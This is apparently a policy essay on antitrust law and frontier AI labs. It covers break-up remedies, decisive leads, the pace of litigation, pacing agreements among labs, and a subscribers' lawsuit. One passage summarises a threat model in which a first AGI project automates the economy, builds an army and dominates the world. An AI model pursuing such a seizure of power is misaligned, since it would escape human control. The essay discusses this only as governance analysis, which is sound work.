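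The committee's job, however, is to enforce an antitrust judgment. Mehta refused to make Google report its investments in AI companies because its violation had not involved any acquisition. A judge could refuse for the same reason to make a lab test its models for help with biological weapons. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that judges may approve settlements with broader relief than they could order after a trial, as long as the terms fall within the general scope of the case and further the purpose of the law the case is based on. Safety reporting might pass that test if the case concerned, say, a lab that had concealed security failures from its customers to win their business. It would be harder to justify in a case about exclusive contracts.

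### Six ways to intervene

The table gives rough judgements of what each intervention would do if the United States applied it to a leading lab or its suppliers. A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

| Intervention | Number of frontier developers | Incentive to race | Security of weights | Power concentration | Burden of supervision |
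|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the lab | One more | Probably stronger | Worse | Less market power, but one more holder of dangerous capabilities | About 30% more, plus the transition |
| Separate cloud from models | Same at first | Unclear | Slightly worse for labs that now own data centres | Much lower | Heavy at first, then lighter |
| Sell investment stakes | Same | Little change | Slightly better | Somewhat lower | Light |
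| Equal access to computing power or interfaces | Probably more with computing power, same with interfaces | Stronger with computing power, weaker with easy switching | Little change | Lower for suppliers | Heavy and permanent |
| Share data, findings or weights | More | Smaller reward for being first, but followers speed up | Much worse if weights are included | Less market power, more holders of dangerous capabilities | Heavy |
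| Require outside evaluators and safety reporting | Same | Little change | Better if evaluators check it | Little change, but misuse is easier to discover | Moderate, and the lab can pay |

Splitting the lab would create a new competitor, which adds to the danger in most of the race models, although each half would at first have less computing power than the original. The figure for supervision comes from applying the New York Fed's formula for banks to two equal halves.

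A law that barred cloud companies from owning AI labs would make Google sell either its cloud business or Google DeepMind. The number of labs would stay the same, but no cloud company could favour its own lab when chips were scarce. An independent cloud company could also tell a regulator how much computing power a lab was using, so the regulator could check the lab's own reports.

Separating Google DeepMind from Google could increase or reduce racing. Google DeepMind would lose Google's advertising revenue, so it might release models sooner to attract investors. It would also have to keep its weights on another company's machines, as OpenAI and Anthropic often do already. A court would be unlikely to order this separation without an illegal merger or something similar, so it would probably require a new statute. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which Congress considered but did not pass,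 would have stopped the largest platforms from owning businesses that use them. The Congressional Research Service notes that such separation may be easier to administer than rules on fair treatment, but is more likely to ban harmless arrangements.

Among structural remedies, courts are most comfortable ordering a company to sell its stake in another, because selling shares reverses a purchase without dividing a working business. In 1961 the Supreme Court made the chemical company du Pont sell its stake of about 23 percent in General Motors, which bought paint and fabrics from du Pont. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is similar in size, and like du Pont, Microsoft supplies the company it partly owns. The government would still have to prove that the stake may substantially lessen competition.

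The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its AI investments, which included shares in Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025. An investor that sold its shares in a lab would lose the access to the lab's secrets that ownership gave it, but a cloud company would still host the lab's weights.

**Equal-access rules** could affect safety differently depending on what they cover. If cloud companies had to rent chips to every lab on the same terms, more labs could afford to train frontier models. If labs had to make their interfaces compatible, customers could switch models more easily, which by the logic of Gan's model would slow the race.

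Equal access to computing power is also hard to enforce. Suppose a training run needs 90 days of uninterrupted work. If a cloud company keeps its own lab's chips running 99 percent of the time and a rival's 95 percent, the rival finishes about four days later. An inspector would struggle to tell whether the delay came from favouritism or ordinary faults. A rule that banned all discrimination could force a cloud company to serve a reckless lab, so it would need an exception like the security conditions in the Google case.

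**Compulsory sharing.** A 1956 settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that other companies then built more inventions on those patents, particularly young and small companies outside the telephone industry. In AI, the same effect would help lagging labs catch up. Based on Gan's model, sharing findings immediately could in theory remove the reward for racing. Sharing weights would create a much larger security problem, because thieves could steal the model from whichever lab had the weakest security.

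An order requiring **evaluators and safety reporting** is the only one of the six interventions that directly addresses dangerous models. But if it binds only one lab, rivals can use the time that lab spends on evaluations to overtake it.

Splitting a lab therefore looks like the worst structural option for safety, because selling stakes and separating cloud from models both reduce power without initially adding another lab to the race. The most useful conduct rules would probably combine outside evaluators, who could catch dangerous shortcuts, with easier switching for customers, which would make those shortcuts less profitable. The case for splitting a lab would be stronger if its lawyers could block the evaluators, or if accidents seemed much less likely than a seizure of power by its owners.

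### Dividing a lab in practice

A hypothetical lab has $12 billion in annual revenue, $8 billion from a consumer chatbot and $4 billion from business customers. It has 600 researchers and a contract to buy $6 billion of computing power a year for eight years. A court orders it to split into two independent companies, one serving consumers and the other serving businesses.

#### The weights

If the lab's best model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, its weights take up two terabytes and fit on an ordinary portable drive, so the court could give each successor a copy. The successors would then be close rivals, starting with the same abilities and hidden flaws. If only one successor got the model, the other would have to rent it and would no longer be a frontier lab. This second plan, which resembles Jackson's for Microsoft, would divide market power without adding a competitor to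 the race, but one company would still control the technology.

Copying a model also can't be undone. If Google had sold Chrome and then won its appeal, it might have bought the browser back. If an appeals court overturned a lab's break-up, it could order the second company to delete its copy of the model, but nobody could be sure that every copy was gone. A court would therefore have good reason to delay the break-up until the appeals ended, even though the model might be obsolete by then.

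Separating everything else would take much longer. The successor companies might share code, passwords and data centres for years, while each had a reason to look at the other's work. Thieves would have more employees to deceive and more temporary connections to exploit.

#### The staff

The court could assign 300 researchers to each company, but it could not make them stay. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. If the 20 people who best understood a crucial stage of training moved to the consumer company, the business company might need a year to replace them.

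The successors could reunite without a merger if one hired most of the other's staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Mayer Brown notes that the FTC is examining whether companies must report such hires in advance. The court could prevent a reunion by forbidding each successor to recruit from the other for a few years, but that would also stop safety researchers from taking what they had learned to the other company.

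#### The computing contract

The court can give the successors equal computing power or equal financial strain, but not both. If they split the contract equally, each owes $3 billion a year. The consumer company has $5 billion left for everything else, but the business company has only $1 billion and may not survive. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the business company owes $2 billion and gets a third of the computing power. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, it would then do research at about 58 percent of the original lab's speed, compared with 82 percent for the consumer company.

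The cloud company would also object, because it signed a contract with one large customer. It might demand that each successor guarantee the other's payments, and the bankruptcy of one could then cause the other to fail. The court would have limited power to change the contract unless the cloud company was also a defendant.

#### The safety teams

Suppose the lab has 60 people who test its models for dangerous capabilities, and a full set of tests takes 40 people no matter how large the lab is. An equal split would leave each successor with 30. Each would need to hire 10 more specialists to do all the tests on time, just as it began competing with a company that had an identical model.

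The court could forbid either successor company to train a larger model until outside evaluators confirmed that its safety team was ready. It could also let the two companies share a testing unit for the first two years. Similarly, after AT&T's break-up, its seven regional companies jointly owned a research organisation, Bellcore. The shared testing unit would need strict limits on what it passed between the companies, or it could leak trade secrets.

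The original lab's voluntary safety promises would not automatically bind the two companies created by a break-up, and the weaker company might drop them to save money. To keep the important promises in force, the court would have to write them into the break-up order, along with a penalty for violating them.

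## Can antitrust law stop a firm that takes a decisive lead in AI?

An American court can split a lab or restrict its contracts only after finding that the lab broke the law. But a lab could take a decisive lead, one so large that rivals and governments can no longer constrain it, without breaking any antitrust law, for example by doing better research.

### What counts as monopolising

The usual test for monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act is whether a firm has monopoly power in some market and acquired or kept that power wilfully, as opposed to growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". The U.S. Supreme Court set out this test in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966). Grinnell, which made fire sprinklers, controlled three alarm companies that together had more than 87 percent of the American business in alarms that alert a staffed central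 station approved by insurers.

The second element was easy to prove. Grinnell's companies had divided up territory and services under agreements dating from 1906 and 1907, bought about 30 competitors, and threatened firms that planned to enter the business. The Court upheld an order that made Grinnell give up its shares in all three companies.

Suppose a lab discovers a training method that puts it two years ahead. Customers leave its rivals, and within a year it has 90 percent of the market. The lab has monopoly power, but it hasn't violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act because it won that power with a better product. Section 1 doesn't apply because the lab made no agreement with a competitor, and the Clayton Act's merger rules don't apply because it didn't buy another company.

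The answer would change if the lab kept its lead by, say, paying chip companies not to supply anyone else. The government can also sue a firm for attempting to monopolise before the firm has a monopoly, but the government must still prove improper conduct.

### What does a leader owe its rivals?

A lab with a decisive lead could refuse to let other labs use its best model, and the refusal would rarely violate American law. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Congress had required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. A customer of one competitor claimed that Verizon had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act by filling competitors' orders late or not at all.

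The Court rejected the claim. It reasoned that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, encourages firms to take risks and innovate. Making a monopolist share its advantage could discourage investment, help competitors collude and force judges to set prices and terms, which they do badly.

There is a narrow exception. A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth for years. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell tickets to its competitor, even at the full retail price. In 1985 the Court let a verdict against the company stand, because giving up profitable sales suggested that it wanted to hurt a rival. Verizon, by contrast, had never voluntarily leased parts of its network or sold them to the public.

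This distinction creates a bad incentive in AI, because it gives a leader that wants to avoid lawsuits a reason to keep its best model to itself from the start. A lab that sells its best model to competitors and later cuts them off looks a little like the ski company, whereas a lab that never sells the model looks more like Verizon.

Some lower courts have made monopolists share an "essential facility", something that competitors need and can't reproduce. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* notes that the Verizon ruling cast doubt on this doctrine. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a law review article, criticises the Court's deference to monopolists, but lower courts still have to follow the ruling.

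### Which market, and who leads it now?

Even if a leading lab behaved badly, the government would have to prove that the lab had monopoly power. That usually starts with defining a market by asking what customers would switch to if the price rose. In 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for du Pont, which made about three-quarters of America's cellophane, because foil, waxed paper and other wrappings competed with cellophane. Grinnell lost a similar argument ten years later because the Court found that watchmen and local alarm bells were not close enough substitutes for its alarm-monitoring service.

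A lab with an exceptional model could fall on either side of this line. It might have 90 percent of sales of models that can complete a month-long software project, 35 percent of sales of all AI models, and 2 percent of what companies spend on software development. A 1945 appeals court decision set out a rule of thumb that 90 percent of a market is enough for a monopoly and 33 percent is not. The choice of market could decide the case, and the lab would surely argue that it competes with human programmers.

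The government may also have to show that the monopoly still exists. In December 2020 the FTC sued Meta for protecting a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained how the market had changed during the case. Americans now spend only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. They mostly watch videos, many of them TikTok-style short clips from strangers. Boasberg therefore counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors and found that Meta had no monopoly.

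The FTC argued that a past violation could still be harming competition. Boasberg replied that Congress lets the agency seek an injunction only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Other judges don't have to follow him, and the Justice Department sues under a different statute. But he cited a 1920 Supreme Court case in which the Court considered a company's current power, so the Justice Department could face a similar argument.

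The leading AI lab changes more often than the leading social network does, so a lab that the government sued as a monopolist might well lose its lead before the trial. If it kept its lead, the evidence of monopoly would get stronger every month, but the lab might also become more powerful.

High profits wouldn't prove the case either. Boasberg thought Meta's profits could come from good advertising technology, successful risks or good management. The FTC had not ruled these out. A lab could also be far ahead and still lose money because it spends so much on research.

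### A model that the firm never sells

Market share measures sales, but a lab might gain more from its best model by keeping it private. Suppose a lab makes 30 percent of all AI sales and also has a model, used only by its own staff, that does the work of 10,000 good researchers. Judged by market share, the lab would look like an ordinary competitor.

If the lab then used the model to design medicines, it could take over much of the drug industry by selling better drugs, and Section 2 wouldn't stop that either. In the Verizon case, the Court said that using power in one market to gain an advantage in another is illegal only if the firm behaves improperly and comes dangerously close to monopolising the second market.

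The lab would also have most of the evidence. Boasberg relied heavily on Meta's own experiments. In one, Meta withheld short videos from some Instagram users and found that users who still saw them spent almost 50 percent more time on the app. When the FTC pointed to falling scores in Meta's user surveys, he mostly accepted the explanation of the Meta executive who ran the surveys.

Boasberg could compare Meta's account with outside events, such as India's ban on TikTok, which showed what people switched to when an app disappeared. Such events would reveal little about a model that only the lab's staff could use. The government's experts would have to examine the model directly, and they might not understand it. In the Verizon case, the Court doubted that an ordinary judge could keep up with technical disputes about telephone networks, which change far more slowly than AI.

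### A government that needs the leader

The government might not want to sue. If the armed forces relied on a lab's model to defend their networks, a president would have good reason to protect the lab. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He added that he would still act against unlawful collaboration. Semafor also reports that companies have begun to cite national security and competition with China when they make deals.

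Cullen O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020) looks for precedents in American history. National security arguments prevailed in some of the best-known episodes but not all. In January 1953 President Truman ended a criminal investigation of the big oil companies on national security grounds, leaving only a civil case. The Defense Department helped AT&T keep its equipment factories, which did military work, in a 1956 antitrust settlement. In 1981 the Defense Secretary urged the government to drop its next case against AT&T, but the Justice Department continued and secured the company's break-up.

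Security concerns can evidently weaken an antitrust case, though they don't always stop it. But the government might have no substitute for a lab with a decisive lead, whereas it could have replaced AT&T's military work at some cost.

A government that felt threatened by a lab wouldn't need antitrust law to act. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a self-described work in progress, considers how the first AGI project might come to dominate the world. The project's AI would quickly lead to much more capable systems, which could automate most of the economy, build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to achieve this, because the company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take control of it.

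This is a reasonable point, though it assumes that officials notice in time. A takeover would also give the same lead to the government rather than spread power. Antitrust law could then do even less, since the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, was not subject to antitrust suits.

### Fifteen doublings

The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and Judge Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025, about 59 months later. The FTC's case against Meta took just as long and produced no remedy. In the much older Grinnell case, the Supreme Court ruled 62 months after the government sued, and the trial judge then had to do more work on the break-up.

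One way to measure AI progress is by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. If that time doubled every four months, it would double about 15 times during a 59-month case. The table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time. It assumes that AI can do one-hour tasks when the case begins and that a person works 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year.

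| Time for task length to double | Doublings in 59 months | Growth in task length | Length of task at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14.8 | About 28,000 times | Nearly 14 years of work |
| 7 months | 8.4 | About 345 times | About two months of work |
| 12 months | 4.9 | About 30 times | Less than a week of work |

This trend might not continue for five years, since a shortage of chips or electricity could slow it. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into power. An AI that can work alone on software for a year might still be unable to run a factory or win an election.

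A court can move faster. Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft's break-up about 25 months after the government sued, still long enough for six doublings at the fastest pace in the table. But his haste helped Microsoft get the order overturned.

The calculation also doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is. If every lab improves at the same pace and the closest rival is four months behind, the leader can do tasks twice as long as its rival can, both when the case begins and when it ends. Delay lets a lead become decisive only if the leader improves faster than its rivals.

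Even a modest difference in pace between labs could make a five-year antitrust case useless. Suppose two labs start level, but one uses its models to speed up its own research, so the length of the tasks they can do doubles every three months instead of every four. After a year, its models can do tasks twice as long as its rival's can. After 59 months, they can do tasks about 30 times as long, and the rival needs another 20 months to reach that level.

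### What could act sooner?

Merger control is the fastest established tool. Companies must report large deals to the US government before completing them and then wait, usually for 30 days. The government doesn't have to prove a monopoly, because the Clayton Act covers deals that "may" lessen competition. On that basis, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1966 against a merger of two brewers, Pabst and Blatz, that together sold less than 5 percent of the country's beer. Courts are much more lenient toward mergers now, but the Act still says "may".

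The government can also challenge an old deal. In 1949 it sued du Pont over shares in General Motors that the company had bought around 1918. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. du Pont & Co* that such a purchase is illegal if, when the government sues, it is reasonably likely to restrain trade or create a monopoly. By the same reasoning, a cloud company's investment in a small lab could become illegal if the lab later became dominant.

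A lab might also try to get ahead by hiring a rival's whole research team. Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would let it examine such deals more closely. From January 2027, California will also require certain companies that report deals to the federal government to notify the state, according to PYMNTS (2026). But merger control can't stop a lab that gets ahead without buying another company or hiring its team.

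#### Interim orders and European rules

A court or agency can sometimes order a firm to stop before a case ends. The FTC can get a preliminary injunction with less proof than it needs for a permanent one. The European Commission can act when it sees an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable damage to competition. In 2019 it used this power for the first time in 18 years, ordering the chipmaker Broadcom to suspend exclusive contracts less than four months after opening an investigation. But an interim order still requires an apparent violation, so it would not help against a lead built on research alone.

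The EU's Digital Markets Act could apply to a firm with such a lead because it doesn't require proof of abuse. A company normally qualifies as a gatekeeper if it has either €7.5 billion in annual EU sales or a market value of €75 billion, and its service has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers in the EU. The company has two months to report that it meets these thresholds, the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, and the company has six months after that to comply. These periods total roughly ten months, or two to three doublings at the four-month pace.

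The Act can even cover a company that doesn't yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one soon. This makes it the most promising existing law for acting early, though it has no category for AI models. But a model that a lab used only internally would have no users to count.

#### California's monopolisation law

California's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act of 1907, has so far covered only agreements between firms. The COMPETE Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will extend it to a firm acting alone from 1 January 2027. Most leading American labs have their headquarters in California, so the state could sue one under its own law if the federal government chose not to.

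State enforcement can matter when the federal government settles. Semafor reports that the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, in early 2026, but a group of states continued the case and won a jury verdict in April.

The National Law Review's *California's Monopolization Act Passes Go* (2026) explains that only the state attorney general and district attorneys can sue under the new single-firm rules, and that they must prove "substantial market power". The law doesn't define this term, so state courts might accept less than federal monopoly power. Courts must treat interpretations of other antitrust laws as "at most instructive", which may let them depart from the Verizon ruling. But the law forbids monopolising rather than having a monopoly, so it probably wouldn't apply to a lead that a lab won by research alone.

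The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version let private parties sue, but the state senate removed that right and brought the bill closer to Section 2, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Senate Strips Private Right of Action* (2026). The American Economic Liberties Project's *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* objects that the senate also dropped a ban on excusing harm in one market by pointing to benefits in another. A dominant lab could therefore argue that the medicines it discovered made up for the high price of its models. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) calls the law a "hollow victory" for some of its biggest supporters.

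#### Liability without fault

Congress could go further and let courts break up a lasting monopoly however the firm got it. Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization Act, which he proposed in the early 1970s but which never passed, came close to this. It would have presumed monopoly power where four or fewer companies made at least half the sales in a market, or where a company's after-tax profit stayed above 15 percent of its net worth for five years in a row. A company could have defended itself by showing that its power came only from valid patents, or that a break-up would lose substantial economies of scale.

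Hart's tests would fit AI badly. The sales test could apply to four labs in a close race, and the profit test would not cover a leader that was still losing money. A version for AI would need a trigger based on capability, such as a lab's best model staying a year ahead of every competitor's. The government would have to test models to apply this trigger, including models that the lab had not released.

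The standard objection to such a law is that it punishes success. Labs close to the threshold would have a reason to slow down, license their methods or publish more of their research. An economist might see this as a drawback, but it might be the main benefit to someone who worries about a decisive lead.

A law against monopoly itself has some precedent. In the Verizon case, the Court noted that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 aimed to eliminate local telephone monopolies, whereas Section 2 forbids only unlawful monopolisation. But the 1996 Act dealt with companies already known to be monopolies, and a law about decisive leads would have to be in force before any firm had one.

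### Too late or unnecessary?

Antitrust law seems able to help only before a firm takes a decisive lead. The government could stop a promising lab from buying its closest rival or signing exclusive contracts for chips, without having to predict which lab would win. Restraining the winner afterwards would be much harder. However, in most of the race models, keeping more labs in the race makes accidents more likely.

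Goldstein and Salib support the view that rivals will keep matching the leading lab within months and that no lab will get far enough ahead to need stopping. Part of their argument is that a model's performance improves with computing power according to a power law, so each further gain takes much more computing power than the one before. For example, if a model's error rate is proportional to its computing power raised to the power of −0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts errors by only 11 percent. A lab that outspends its rivals ten to one therefore gains a fairly small advantage, and cheaper training methods soon let others match it.

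This argument fits the record so far, and if it continues to hold, the weakness of Section 2 won't matter much. But it only explains why spending more doesn't produce a lasting lead. A lab could also pull ahead by keeping a discovery secret or by having models do most of its research. Goldstein and Salib's evidence comes from released models, which others could study or imitate.

I find the relaxed view more plausible for the next year or two than for the next ten. The two views imply different things about the gap between the leader and its followers, so the government could look for signs that the gap is widening. Public test scores would show this only for released models. To learn about unreleased ones, the government would need evaluators inside the labs or a law requiring labs to report what their internal models can do.

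## Does antitrust law stop AI labs from slowing down together?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act might stop several labs from agreeing to slow down, even though it can't stop one lab from pulling ahead by itself. Lawyers call a deal to slow down a pacing agreement. Supporters want one because a single lab achieves little by slowing down while its rivals keep going.

### How courts judge agreements between rivals

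American courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se. If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less, a court won't ask whether the deal did harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, under which only benefits for competition, such as better or cheaper products, can outweigh the harm.

A restriction that would be illegal by itself can be lawful if it is reasonably necessary for a useful joint project. Courts call such a restriction an ancillary restraint. Suppose two labs test each other's unreleased models, and each promises not to copy what it learns. The promise limits competition a little, but without it neither lab would hand over its model. If the labs also agreed to delay their next models by a year, they would struggle to show that the testing required the delay.

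*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes it hard for labs to defend a joint slowdown on safety grounds. The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which ruled out competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can decide otherwise. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would practically repeal the Act.

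Labs therefore can't defend a pacing agreement by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous, although that is the main reason to want one. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that a promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than joint safety research by labs that each set their own timetable.

NCAA v. Board of Regents, a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football, might help the labs somewhat. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) had imposed limits on price and output on its member colleges. The Court called such limits "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act forbids, but it still applied the rule of reason, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules. The NCAA lost anyway, and the labs' argument would be weaker, because they can build AI without any agreement. They could argue that customers won't trust frontier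 models until labs agree on how to test them, and that a short pause is ancillary to the testing. That might justify a pause of a few weeks but probably not a general limit on progress.

### From sharing threats to limiting speed

Sharing information about threats is the form of cooperation with the least antitrust risk. If OpenAI discovers a trick that gets past its model's safeguards, it can warn Anthropic without revealing its prices or plans. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyberattacks in this way was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

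The harder cases involve sharing something with commercial value. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected companies access to its Mythos model so that they can find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. Anthropic can usually choose its own partners, but if the partners jointly decided to keep one of their rivals out, the arrangement would look like a boycott. Admitting everyone would avoid that problem, but it would also give many more people a powerful hacking tool. Keeping the group small and sharing the repairs widely would be safer.

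Joint testing usually comes under the rule of reason. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided testing unreleased models for fear of regulators, though they may simply have wanted to protect their secrets. Tests of unreleased models can reveal what a rival is about to launch and when. An independent evaluator could test both models and tell each lab only about the dangers.

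Common safety standards are also usually lawful, but a European case shows how cooperation on them can break the law. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They had held technical meetings with Daimler about systems that clean diesel exhaust, and the three reached an understanding that none of them would clean it better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks of cleaning fluid.

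AI labs would repeat the carmakers' mistake if they agreed that 5 percent of their computing power was enough for safety and that none of them would use more. A minimum standard that any lab may exceed avoids this problem.

Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that protected the public, labs in a pacing agreement would be holding back technology that might endanger it. But European law restricts agreements that limit technical development in either case. Its written exception doesn't cover agreements that let members eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market, so it would be difficult for an agreement among all the leading labs to qualify.

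An agreement to limit development speed is the most likely of the four to be illegal. Amodei has suggested that labs could limit the computing power they use for training, the kind of training they do, and their use of AI to improve AI. A shared cap on computing power closely resembles an agreement to produce less. His proposed capability checkpoints look more like a safety standard, because a lab that met the safety requirements could continue at any speed.

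### Who thinks the labs need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between the labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Sam Altman replied that the labs didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express.

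Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established labs stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

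Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Mondaq quotes Lina Khan, who led the FTC, as saying existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

Kanter and Lehane are probably right that antitrust law already allows labs to share threat information and do most joint testing. But this doesn't mean that labs may lawfully agree on how fast to develop AI. Part of the dispute arises because people use "safety cooperation" to mean both. If labs can already share warnings and test results, a waiver would mainly add permission to slow down together, which is also where the danger of a cartel is greatest.

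The industry's request seems to have grown since September. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. On the same day, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed its own structure for safety talks. PYMNTS describes resistance from lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

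The Justice Department has been more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. In November, it made Woodward one of two leaders of a task force on AI enforcement, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The department published AI guidance on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors judge companies' compliance programmes, according to Eslinger's *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo* (2026). It doesn't address whether two labs may agree to pause.

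### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which the complaint calls SpaceXAI). They claim the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. They want to represent other subscribers, collect three times their losses and stop the alleged agreement.

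The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because no price went up. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) explains that they allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Subscribers pay partly for future improvements, so they get less for the same fee if the labs slow down. For example, if slower progress made a subscription worth $1 a month less, 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and the companies could owe $360 million because antitrust damages can be tripled.

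The plaintiffs admit that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product, because models take months to develop. Even if progress does slow, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how fast models would have improved without the agreement. The labs could blame a shortage of chips or harder research problems for the slowdown.

The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and uses his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. Using the request this way gives companies a reason not to ask the government for permission in public, which is bad for everyone if they talk privately instead.

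I doubt that the public statements amount to an illegal agreement. Altman agreed that labs needed to "pace the frontier" but didn't accept any particular limit on speed. He specifically committed to admitting embedded evaluators, which a lab can do without its rivals. OpenAI also had its own reasons for pausing training. The plaintiffs may have a stronger argument about the companies' working group, which they say has met regularly since July, if its records include discussions of release dates or training plans.

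A case about memory chips suggests that evidence of an actual slowdown could also help the AI subscribers. In November, a judge in the same federal district allowed a lawsuit to proceed against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for allegedly coordinating to restrict supply. The judge compared the alleged conduct to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead*. Those plaintiffs could point to simultaneous production cuts. The AI subscribers have more open statements of agreement but no slowdown in products.

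The AI lawsuit is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, the judge refused to let it leave the joint case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement. The court had scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

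### What would the Banks–Schiff bill allow?

A bill before Congress is narrower than what the companies reportedly want. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July, before Amodei's essay. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes it as a safe harbour, meaning companies would be protected if they met its conditions. They could share threat information and coordinate defences against certain national security risks, but the laws on price-fixing and monopolisation would still apply.

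The sponsors are particularly worried about distillation attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Their announcement emphasises attacks by foreign adversaries (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). If OpenAI found thousands of fake accounts copying its model, the bill would let it warn Anthropic and coordinate a response. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports such a bill because legal uncertainty can deter legitimate cooperation.

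An earlier House proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, went further. Offered by Representative Bob Latta in June, it would exempt exchanges of information or assistance made solely to coordinate strategies for reducing AI security risks, including through delay. That comes close to permitting an agreement to slow down, but a court would still have to decide whether the exemption protected the delay itself or only the discussions about it.

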